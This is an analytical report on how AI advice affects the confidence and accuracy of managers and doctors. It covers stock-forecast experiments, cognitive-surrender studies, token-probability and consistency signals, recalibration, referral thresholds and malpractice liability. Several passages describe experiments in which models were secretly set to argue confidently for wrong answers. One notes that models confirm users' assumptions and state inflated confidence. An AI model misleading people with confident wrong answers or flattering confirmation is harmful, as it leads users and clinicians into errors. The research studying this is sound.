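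*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. Çelebi reports over 300 participants, but Parra-Moyano and colleagues' summary in Harvard Business Review gives "nearly 300", which is probably the safer figure.

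Because participants were randomly assigned to consult ChatGPT or discuss with others, the $7.31 difference is good evidence that ChatGPT led to higher forecasts than discussion did. It is harder to tell how much of the difference came from ChatGPT, because no group made a second forecast without consulting anyone. If such a group would have kept its first forecasts, ChatGPT accounts for 70% of the difference. If thinking again would have raised forecasts by $5, nearly all of the difference came from the discussions.

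The finding about accuracy depends on where the price ended up. If average participants from the two groups start with the same forecast, the one who raises it by $5.11 gets closer to the actual price only if that price is more than $2.56 (half of $5.11) above the first forecast. The one who lowers it by $2.20 gets closer only if the price is more than $1.10 below the first forecast.

| Actual price compared with first forecast | Raising by $5.11 | Lowering by $2.20 |
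|---|---|---|
| More than $1.10 below | Less accurate | More accurate |
| From $1.10 below to $2.56 above | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| More than $2.56 above | More accurate | Less accurate |

The reported result matches the first row. Had Nvidia's share price risen strongly that month, the same revisions would have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. Adding participants would not have solved this problem, because everyone's error depended on the same share price. To find out whether ChatGPT makes managers too optimistic, researchers would need forecasts for many companies over many months, including months when prices rose.

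The evidence on confidence is also indirect. Parra-Moyano and colleagues treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence. Such forecasts became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after discussion. But a manager who copies a figure such as $142.50 from ChatGPT may be no surer of it than of a round $140. Asking participants for a range they were 80% sure would contain the price would have measured confidence more directly.

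### Why might ChatGPT have raised the forecasts?

Çelebi lists five explanations. ChatGPT may have extrapolated the rising trend, and it lacks the wariness a person feels about a price that has climbed very high. Managers may have trusted its answers too much because they were detailed and confident, and access to ChatGPT may have made them think they knew more than they did. People in the discussion groups, by contrast, heard other views and may have moderated their forecasts to avoid looking naive.

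The experiment didn't test these explanations separately, because ChatGPT and a group of colleagues differ in all five respects. A test of authority, for instance, would compare a detailed answer from ChatGPT with a brief, hesitant one that contains the same forecast. A test of the missing social check would let some managers discuss ChatGPT's answer with colleagues, which the researchers recommend but no group in the experiment tried.

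Separate evidence supports the first explanation. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank them for the following week, repeating this for 1,283 sets of shares. GPT-4o favoured recent winners, but in these data recent winners tended to do worse afterwards, so its rankings were slightly negatively correlated with actual returns. Prompting the model to reflect first on research into this mistake reduced the tendency by only about 30%. The models show the biases despite "knowing" the concepts, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026).

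Chen, Green and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's calibration by giving it ten years of monthly returns for a share. They asked it to forecast the next month's return and give a range with an 80% chance of containing it. Across 500 cases, the forecasts averaged 2.0% and the actual returns averaged 1.1%. The ranges contained the actual return about 69% of the time, so the model was overconfident by 11 percentage points. Ranges taken directly from the past returns would have contained it 78% of the time.

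A finance director might still gain from the model's ranges. Chen, Green and colleagues point out that GPT-4o did not show the extreme overconfidence that surveys have found in chief financial officers. An overconfident model can still improve the calibration of someone who is more overconfident than it is.

### Two models, two views of the same company

The model a manager uses can also change the forecast. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to forecast the share price and earnings per share of 4,978 Chinese companies about six months ahead. The table shows the average forecasts and outcomes in yuan, calculated from the paper's figures.

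| | Actual average | ChatGPT 4.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 19.28 | 21.97 | 19.55 |
| Earnings per share | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.77 |

ChatGPT overestimated both share prices and earnings. DeepSeek was close to the average share price but also overestimated earnings. ChatGPT's price forecasts missed by 12.3% more than DeepSeek's on average, but the same figures imply that DeepSeek missed by about 8.8 yuan, almost half the average share price. Neither model's forecast would be much use for an investment.

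Cao and colleagues also report that ChatGPT's errors on earnings were 67.8% larger. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because it implies that DeepSeek's forecasts were off by about 2.7 yuan per share when the average company earned only 0.59 yuan. A few extreme forecasts may have distorted the averages.

Missing information seems to explain most of the gap between the models. The average company appeared in 27 substantial articles in Chinese media over two years but in fewer than two in US media. When Cao and colleagues added summaries of the Chinese articles to the prompt, ChatGPT's forecasts fell, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the gap disappeared. The gap was also small for US companies and for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. Letting both models search the web reduced the gap in price forecasts by 78%.

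A manager can't correct for this by marking down every ChatGPT forecast, because ChatGPT was more pessimistic than DeepSeek about companies whose good news had appeared mainly in China. Giving it local news is safer, but a manager who knows too little about a company to notice what is missing may not think to do this.

The experiment made the task unusually hard. The models were given only a company's name and ticker symbol and told not to look anything up, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. An analyst would normally include the current price and latest accounts in the prompt. Cao and colleagues also did not ask for the models' confidence, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT was less confident about the companies it had the least information about.

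No managers took part either. Cao and colleagues did find that after ChatGPT's release, US analysts became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies than analysts in China did, particularly where US media had missed bad news. They call this evidence only suggestive because they don't know which analysts used AI. China also abandoned its strict Covid policy within weeks of the release, and analysts in the two countries may have judged that change differently. The corresponding estimate for US companies was about two thirds as large, though not statistically significant, so the contrast between Chinese and US companies is less sharp than it first appears.

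### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. The idea is close to automation bias but covers a broader habit of dependence. They tested it with puzzles that have an appealing wrong answer and a right one that takes more thought. In the first of three experiments, some of the 359 participants worked alone, and the others could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the appealing wrong answer to others.

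People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the assistant available, they solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

That last figure overstates surrender, because many people would have reached the planted answer by themselves. A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy, which was 14 percentage points across all the puzzles, but people consulted the assistant on only about half of them. If having the assistant available made no difference on the others, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people asked for it.

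Shaw and Nave compared participants' confidence and accuracy with and without AI, a comparison that the main trials with doctors lack. Participants rated their overall confidence at 65.3% alone and 77.0% with the assistant. About half of the assistant's answers were wrong, as in the altered group of the Pakistani trial with doctors, so overall accuracy with it was only about 51%.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
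|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 65.3% | 45.8% | 19.5 points |
| With the assistant | 77.0% | about 51% | about 26 points |

People became slightly more accurate and considerably more overconfident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about as confident when the assistant was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

But trusting the assistant was reasonable. The same kind of break-even calculation as for doctors shows that, at these rates, using an assistant gives better results than working alone if it is right more than about 36% of the time. Most assistants in use would easily exceed that rate on such puzzles. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. The difficulty is recognising when the system is wrong.

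Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people. They may well be, but the participants came from a university laboratory and an online panel, and they solved puzzles that required no knowledge of a business. A manager who knows the customers and the product has more to check an answer against, but one in a hurry may check less. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle reduced accuracy whether the assistant was right or wrong.

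### Where AI helps with business decisions

In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants realistic tasks to do with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. But on a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution.

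That problem combined a spreadsheet with interview notes, and the decisive details were in the notes. An answer based on the spreadsheet alone could look complete and still be wrong, so the problem is a good business example of shallow reasoning. Current models might solve it, so the 19-point difference doesn't indicate how often AI misleads consultants today. Different consultants did the two kinds of work, so the experiment doesn't show the same person gaining on one and losing on the other. It still shows that one tool can help with some of a firm's work and harm other work.

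Chen, Green and colleagues cite other studies, on narrower tasks, in which AI improved the work of individual investors, stock analysts, auditors and debt collectors, and the selection of company directors. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information in recommendations from four AI systems. It also found that the systems could beat the market with suitable guidance and human supervision. This is some evidence that a competent supervisor helps, though beating the market in one period can also be luck.

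A model may also avoid some errors that managers make. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT for biases that matter in operations management, the running of production, stock and services. According to *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), an INFORMS press release about the published study, the model showed human-like biases in nearly half of 18 tests. It was overconfident and favoured information that supported existing assumptions, but it did not show the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing a failing project because of money already spent.

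Such a model could give useful advice to a manager who can't bring himself to close a loss-making product line. But if he asks it for reasons to keep going, it might give him the argument he wants, because it tends to confirm assumptions. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their own, so it can't show which effect would be stronger. GPT-4 was more accurate on calculations but sometimes more biased on questions of judgement. Both models are old, so the results don't describe what managers use now, and the tests are worth repeating.

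### Why managers' errors are harder to find than doctors'

A biopsy or blood test often shows within days whether a diagnosis was right. A company that opens a factory on a model's advice may wait years to learn whether the factory is profitable, and it never learns how one built elsewhere would have done. In hiring, a company sees how the people it hired performed but not how the rejected candidates would have, so a tool that wrongly rejects good applicants could look accurate for a long time.

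Managers may also disagree about what counts as success. If a company enters a new market, gains customers and loses money, one director may call the decision a mistake while another calls it an investment. Doctors disagree about treatment too, but most studies of diagnosis could score answers against an agreed diagnosis. The business experiments with clear results used share prices, puzzles or constructed problems, which are easier to score than most questions of strategy.

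Even where success is clear, a company may make too few decisions to check a model's calibration. Suppose a model says that each of a company's projects has an 80% chance of meeting its target. With *n* independent projects, the standard error of the observed success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

For a shortfall of ten percentage points to stand out from chance, the standard error should be no more than about five points, which takes 64 projects. A company with ten large projects a year would need more than six years of records, and would probably have replaced the model several times by then. It would need even more projects if their outcomes weren't independent, which is likely because one recession can make them all miss their targets. A busy hospital could collect 64 confirmed diagnoses much sooner.

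Routine decisions are easier to check. A retailer forecasting weekly demand for thousands of products, or a bank estimating the chance of default on many small loans, can compare probabilities with outcomes about as well as a hospital can. To learn whether consulting the model improved the decision, they also need to record the manager's own estimate before he sees the model's.

Slow feedback may also affect how carefully managers treat AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who were paid for correct answers and told immediately whether each one was correct rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. Managers can get bonuses for good decisions, but they can't learn immediately whether they were right about a factory or a senior appointment.

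## What reduces overconfidence and uncritical reliance?

Hospitals can get better confidence scores than the ones in a model's own answers, and use them to choose which answers a doctor checks first. Getting doctors to act on a warning is harder. In one randomized trial, a traffic-light signal beside the AI's advice improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but the errors in that advice were probably easier to detect than the mistakes a model makes on its own. Every remedy also has a drawback, such as extra checks on answers that were right, and most work less well once the patients or the model change.

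### The probability behind an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token it could write next. When it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the token probability is the probability it calculated for "B". Suppose it gave B 97% on one question, but on another gave B 55% and C 40%. If someone asks for its confidence, it may write "95%" both times, even though it gave B a much lower probability on the second question.

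*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Stated confidence was typically between 90 and 100 out of 100. Token probabilities predicted correctness better for every model, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87 (the detailed results give 0.70 for GPT-3.5). The table shows four of the models. Its last two columns use the token-probability cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

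| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above cut-off | Right below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |

Using token probabilities to decide which of GPT-4o's answers a doctor should check would catch more errors, with fewer referrals, than using its stated confidence. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so it made 11 errors per 100. If a doctor checked every answer below the best token-probability cut-off, that would mean checking about 28 answers per 100 and catching nine or ten of the errors. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, the doctor would check about 38 and catch eight.

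A doctor still couldn't read the token probability as the chance that an answer is correct. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a probability of 99% counts as doubtful. Its Brier score barely improved, from 0.10 with stated confidence to 0.09 with token probabilities. The token probabilities rank the answers usefully, but most of them are too high.

Reading token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. However, not every company makes them available, so Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini. They also told the models to give only a letter and a confidence score. A reasoning model has usually chosen an answer by the time it writes the letter, so the letter's probability may be close to 100% even when the reasoning is poor. Open questions are harder, since a model can word the same diagnosis in many ways.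 Token probabilities from two small models were also much less reliable on exam questions from mainland China, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.59. A hospital therefore can't assume that a signal that worked on one set of questions will work on the ones it needs answered.

### Asking the same question many times

To measure sample consistency, a hospital runs the same question through the model repeatedly and counts how often the answers agree. If 18 of 20 runs produce the same diagnosis, agreement is 90%. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

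Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested this on newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times. The most useful signal combined agreement with stated confidence. If a model chose option A in 12 of 20 runs, with a mean stated confidence of 80%, option A's score was

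$$\frac{12}{20} \times 80\% = 48\%$$

The AUROC of this combined score was 0.826 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.767 for GPT-5. The score was also the only measure significantly correlated with correctness in all four models, though the correlation was weak for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 94 cases, and the confidence interval for Gemini's AUROC runs from 0.73 to 0.92.

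The combined score also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-5 and Claude, but this is weaker evidence than the AUROC. The combined score is the product of two fractions, so it is never higher than either, and any method that lowers an overconfident model's scores will usually make it look better calibrated. The AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

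Twenty runs use about 20 times as much computing as one, and Han and colleagues found that reasoning models already took much longer and used more tokens than GPT-4o. For open questions, someone also has to decide whether "heart attack" and "acute coronary syndrome" count as the same answer. And repetition can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, as the mARC-QA results showed.

### Recalibrating on local cases

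Recalibration replaces a model's confidence with the accuracy that the hospital has observed at that confidence. If the 100 answers in the earlier example came from the hospital's own patients, its software would display 85% whenever the model states 95%, and 60% whenever it states 70%. A common method uses a single number, the temperature *T*, to shrink the log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_{new}}{1-p_{new}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

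With *T* = 1.7, a confidence of 95% becomes 85% and one of 70% becomes 62%, so one number removes nearly all the overconfidence.

Recalibration doesn't help identify errors, because it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. It is therefore better suited to token probabilities, which rank answers well but are too high, than to stated confidence, which is also too high and often ranks answers badly.

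Most of the effort goes into collecting confirmed diagnoses. The example has only 20 answers at 70% confidence, and 12 of them (60%) are right. The standard error is 11 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Reducing the standard error to five points would take 96 such answers, or about 480 cases if one answer in five has 70% confidence.

The correction can also become wrong when the patients change. Suppose a tool flags a disease in 90% of patients who have it and in 10% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, 79% of the flags are right. In a general practice where 5% have it, only 32% are right. If a hospital group recalibrates the tool at the clinic and then uses it at the practice, the tool will display 79% confidence for flags that are right 32% of the time.

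Updating the model can also make a cut-off unreliable, even if the patients stay the same. In Bentegeac and colleagues' experiment, the best token-probability cut-off ranged from 91% for Llama 3.1 8B to nearly 100% for GPT-4o, so a cut-off that suits one model may be useless for its replacement. The hospital has to collect new cases after each update, and the supplier may change the model again before the hospital has enough.

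### When should a tool decline to answer?

If the tool in the 100-answer example answers only at 95% confidence, its error rate falls from 20% (20 in 100) to 15% (12 in 80), but it also withholds 12 right answers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does compared with a referral.

Let *E* be the cost of an error that reaches the patient and *R* the cost of referring a case to a senior doctor, including the delay. If the senior doctor is always right, it pays to refer an answer with probability *p* of being right when

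$$(1-p)E > R, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

The table applies this to the 100 answers and measures every cost in referrals.

| Cost of one error | Refer when accuracy is below | Total cost: refer none | Total cost: refer the 20 at 70% | Total cost: refer all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40 | 44 | 100 |
| 5 | 80% | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 90% | 200 | 140 | 100 |

Having the tool answer only when it is at least 95% confident is the best of these policies if one error is as bad as five referrals. If an error is only as bad as two referrals, the tool should answer every case, and if it is as bad as ten, the hospital should refer every case.

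Overconfidence is harmful when errors are expensive. If an error costs as much as ten referrals, a hospital should refer any case where the model's answer is less than 90% likely to be right. When the model states 95% confidence, it is right only 85% of the time, so even those answers need checking. A hospital that believed the stated 95% would refer only 20 cases, and its total cost would equal that of 140 referrals, compared with 100 if it referred every case.

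The harm caused by delay can change the threshold a lot. Referring a rash that can wait until Monday does little harm, so the threshold should be high. For a possible stroke, waiting for a senior doctor may do nearly as much harm as a wrong answer, so the threshold should be much lower. It should also be lower if the senior doctor makes mistakes. If he is wrong in one referred case in ten, the threshold drops by ten percentage points, and it drops further if he gets so many referrals that he has too little time for each.

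Doctors face a similar calculation when they decide whether to treat. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile:

$$p^* = \frac{harm}{harm + benefit}$$

If the benefit of treating someone who has a disease is nine times the harm of treating someone who doesn't, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. So a patient may need treatment even when a model correctly predicts that they probably don't have the disease.

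Telling a model how serious each kind of error is may not make it decide accordingly. Liu and colleagues asked four open models to use the records of 768 women to classify each as at high or low risk of diabetes. Using three wordings, they described a missed case as anywhere from 20 times as serious as a false alarm to one-twentieth as serious. The models' internal information about risk was about as good as that from conventional statistical methods, but their answers responded correctly to the stated seriousness of both errors in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. In most of the others, a larger number moved the answers in the same direction whether it described missed cases or false alarms.

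The small models Moon tested also responded poorly to a stated threshold, so it seems safer for a hospital to take a probability from the model and apply the threshold in separate software. Both experiments used fairly small or old open models, and those Liu and colleagues tested had to answer without reasoning first. Current reasoning models might respond better to stated penalties.

### Checking revisions against new evidence

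A threshold applies to one answer at a time, but a tool that follows a patient must also weigh its earlier estimates. Zeng and Zhang's main model gave too much weight to old risk estimates in the record, and they first tried to correct this with prompts. Telling the model to assess the current evidence before considering its earlier assessment reduced that assessment's influence by 1.4 percentage points but didn't reduce the average error. When the prompt warned that the earlier assessment might be wrong, the share of estimates that became less accurate rose by four points.

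Their alternative, evidence-validated updating, uses two estimates, one made with the earlier assessment and one without it. A separate rule scores changes in the patient's oxygen, breathing rate and blood gases. The system keeps the estimate made with the earlier assessment if it is the higher of the two and the measurements have clearly worsened, or if it is the lower and they have clearly improved. Otherwise, it uses the estimate made without the earlier assessment.

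| When the system uses the earlier assessment | Share of later estimates that use it | Less accurate, among estimates whose accuracy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 60.4% |
| Evidence score of at least 2 | 5.6% | 46.9% |
| Evidence score of at least 3 | 1.7% | 41.6% |

The rule kept 258 of 3,503 revisions at the middle setting. When Zeng and Zhang kept 258 at random instead, about 60% of the changes were still harmful, so the rule did select more reliable revisions.

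Even so, the average error was 0.05 percentage points higher than when the model never saw an earlier assessment. These results suggest a hospital would do just as well by hiding the earlier assessment from the model, which needs no rule. This might not hold when an earlier assessment contains something missing from the current data, such as a remark the patient made on the first day. The experiment used mainly measurements and left out the doctors' notes, so it couldn't show this benefit of keeping the assessment. The rule also covers only breathing, and someone would have to write and test another for each new condition.

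### Putting doubt into words

A better score helps only if the doctor sees and responds to it. Researchers tested hedged wording before anyone tested coloured warnings on doctors. In an experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) found that answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

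*Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large for that. "Most likely" produced as much reliance as "I am sure", which is worrying because doctors use "most likely" for the leading diagnosis on a list, and that diagnosis may have a probability of only 30%.

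Hedges are easy to add, but they reduce trust in right answers as well as wrong ones. If people almost never rely on hedged answers, they will ignore a great deal of good advice from a model that hedges at the wrong times. This is a real risk when the model bases its hedges on its stated confidence, which often barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A disclaimer on every answer gives readers no reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

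### A traffic light for doctors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the Pakistani trial of planted errors, have since tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, beside each recommendation, a confidence rating with a red, orange or green light.

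Three language models produced the light by rating their confidence in the recommendation. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the raters was also the adviser. The light is red if their mean confidence is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 (mean 85) give a red light, and ratings of 100, 100 and 97 (mean 99) give an orange one.

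Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The scoring described by Syfrah (2026), a clinical trial registry, gave 18 points for the most accurate leading diagnosis and at most one point for each finding or next step. Longer answers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gain. But the low end of the interval is close to zero, so a second trial could easily find a much smaller effect.

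The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with sound and flawed advice. If the signals made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points. If they also led doctors to reject some sound advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger, but it came with a loss on the sound ones. The trial also combined the accuracy figure with the light, so it can't show whether the light would work alone.

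The planted errors probably made the light more accurate than it would be in a hospital. GPT-5.1 had not made these errors itself, so it had no particular tendency to rate them highly. It may well rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two models may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar texts. A fairer test would use mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own.

False alarms would also be more common in ordinary use. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights are justified. If only a tenth are wrong, that falls to 31%, and doctors may learn to ignore the light. The review of red alerts in the Kenyan clinics found that clinicians don't always respond even when alerts are mostly sound.

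The light requires three extra model ratings for each recommendation, which is practical for a difficult diagnosis but adds up in a busy clinic. A green light on a wrong answer could also do more harm than no light. Showing green only when the ratings are unanimously certain makes this error rarer, but most good advice then gets an orange light.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Doctors can also write down their own diagnosis before they look at the AI's. If the two differ, the doctor has to choose between them instead of just accepting the AI's.

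There is little evidence that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice prevents errors. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' trial and the managers who forecast Nvidia's share price all did this, and wrong advice still misled some of them. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so wrong advice might have done more harm without this step. Everett and colleagues tested both orders and found a benefit in each, so doctors evidently don't have to commit first to gain from the tool.

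The step takes time in every case, including the many where the doctor and the tool agree. It could also anchor doctors to their own mistakes. This might help explain why some doctors in Chanda and colleagues' trial kept a wrong first answer when the tool was right, though the trial didn't test that explanation.

A better reason to record doctors' first judgements is that they let a hospital measure how the tool affects doctors' decisions. If the hospital keeps only the final diagnosis, it can't tell whether the tool corrected a doctor, misled one or made no difference. Chanda and colleagues could count both the errors doctors corrected and the right answers they abandoned only because they had the first answers.

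## Who is legally responsible when an AI-supported decision goes wrong?

In the United States, a patient harmed by wrong AI advice will usually find it easiest to sue the doctor who accepted it, and often the hospital as well. Claims against the developer are harder to win. In the EU, a new directive makes such claims easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Companies that use AI to screen job applicants or insurance claims are subject to ordinary discrimination and contract law. US courts have let several large cases against such companies go ahead but have not yet decided whether the companies broke the law.

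### A doctor accepts a confident wrong diagnosis

Suppose a 45-year-old woman arrives at an American emergency department with chest pain and slight breathlessness. The hospital's decision-support tool, which runs on a language model, diagnoses a strained muscle with 95% confidence. The doctor agrees and sends her home without testing for a blood clot. Two days later a clot in her lungs stops her heart, and she survives with brain damage.

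She could sue the doctor for negligence. She would have to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care (rarely in dispute between doctor and patient), fell below the standard of care, and caused her injury by doing so. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same situation, and each side usually calls expert witnesses to say what that is. She loses if competent emergency doctors would also have sent her home, even though the diagnosis was wrong. If they would have ordered a blood test for clots, the tool's 95% is a weak defence, because the doctor could have ordered the test whatever the screen showed.

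The AI's advice might still help the doctor in a borderline case, since a jury may think it reasonable to give some weight to a tool that the hospital chose and that is usually right. It helps much less if the tool included no question about the patient's swollen calf and the doctor didn't ask about it either.

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. Many American emergency doctors work for outside contractors, so to hold the hospital liable for their negligence, a patient may have to show that it presented the doctor as its own. The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it never tested the tool on its own patients or kept an old confidence cut-off after the supplier updated the model.

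She would probably rely on product liability in a claim against the developer. In most states the seller of a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the seller was. But a tool that is wrong in one of every twenty cases isn't defective just because it was wrong in hers. She usually has to show that a safer design was feasible or that the warnings were inadequate. Overconfidence gives her a better argument than the error itself. If the developer's own tests showed that answers displayed with 95% confidence were right only 85% of the time, the display misled doctors, and the developer could have fixed it at little expense by recalibrating the tool.

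She would still face several obstacles. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which product liability doesn't cover. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design. For drugs and medical devices, a maker's duty is generally to warn the doctor rather than the patient. A developer that told doctors to verify every answer will argue that it met this duty.

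Causation may be the hardest part. If the defect is the inflated confidence, the question is what the doctor would have done had the tool given the same wrong diagnosis with an accurate confidence. Let *m*₁ be the share of doctors who would miss the clot when the tool shows 95%, and *m*₀ the share who would miss it when the tool shows 85%. If the lower figure never causes a miss, the probability that the inflated figure caused a particular miss is

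$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{m_1}$$

With *m*₁ at 50% and *m*₀ at 40%, this probability is 20%. Civil courts normally require more than 50%, so the claim fails, even though the display would have led one doctor in ten to miss a clot. If the accurate figure would have cut misses to 20%, the probability is 60% and the claim could succeed. Courts don't decide cases by such statistics alone, but experiments would be useful evidence. The closest experiment is Qazi and colleagues' traffic-light trial. It found a modest gain in reasoning scores, which doesn't suggest that most misses would have disappeared.

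### The doctor overrules correct advice

Now suppose the tool warns of a clot with 95% confidence, but the doctor diagnoses a strained muscle. The patient's injury and the standard of care are the same. A claim against the developer is no longer promising, because the tool's advice was right. The hospital is still liable for a doctor it employs, and perhaps for its own negligence if it had no procedure for overriding a serious warning.

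The doctor's legal position is now weaker, because the record shows the correct diagnosis and when the doctor saw it. That makes it hard to argue that nobody would have thought of a clot. The doctor may still have met the standard of care if they examined the patient, used an accepted checklist for clots and wrote down why the warning was probably false.

Lawsuits will also distort the picture of how often doctors are right to overrule these tools. When a doctor rejects wrong advice and the patient does well, nobody sues. Only mistaken rejections reach a court, so a doctor who mainly wants to avoid a lawsuit has a reason to follow the tool more often than its accuracy justifies.

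### What mock jurors decide

American courts appear to have decided very few malpractice cases about language models, so the best evidence of how juries might react comes from experiments. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults short scenarios in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care brought no similar protection.

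A 2025 study of radiologists' liability, published in NEJM AI, tested more conditions. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 1,334 English-speaking adults in the US read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and decided whether the radiologist was liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each of two cases. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

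AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had found what the radiologist missed, but that information about the AI's error rates weakened this effect. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 133 people read each version of each case, so only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more between two versions would stand out from chance.

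Jurors' reaction to the error rates is understandable but not obviously right. Suppose that 32% of a tool's flags are correct, as in the earlier example of a general practice. A 32% chance of a brain bleed is a very good reason to look at the scan again, yet a juror who hears that 68% of flags are false alarms may conclude that the radiologist could reasonably dismiss one. The legal test is whether a competent radiologist would have looked again, and that depends on the harm from a miss as well as on how often the flag is wrong.

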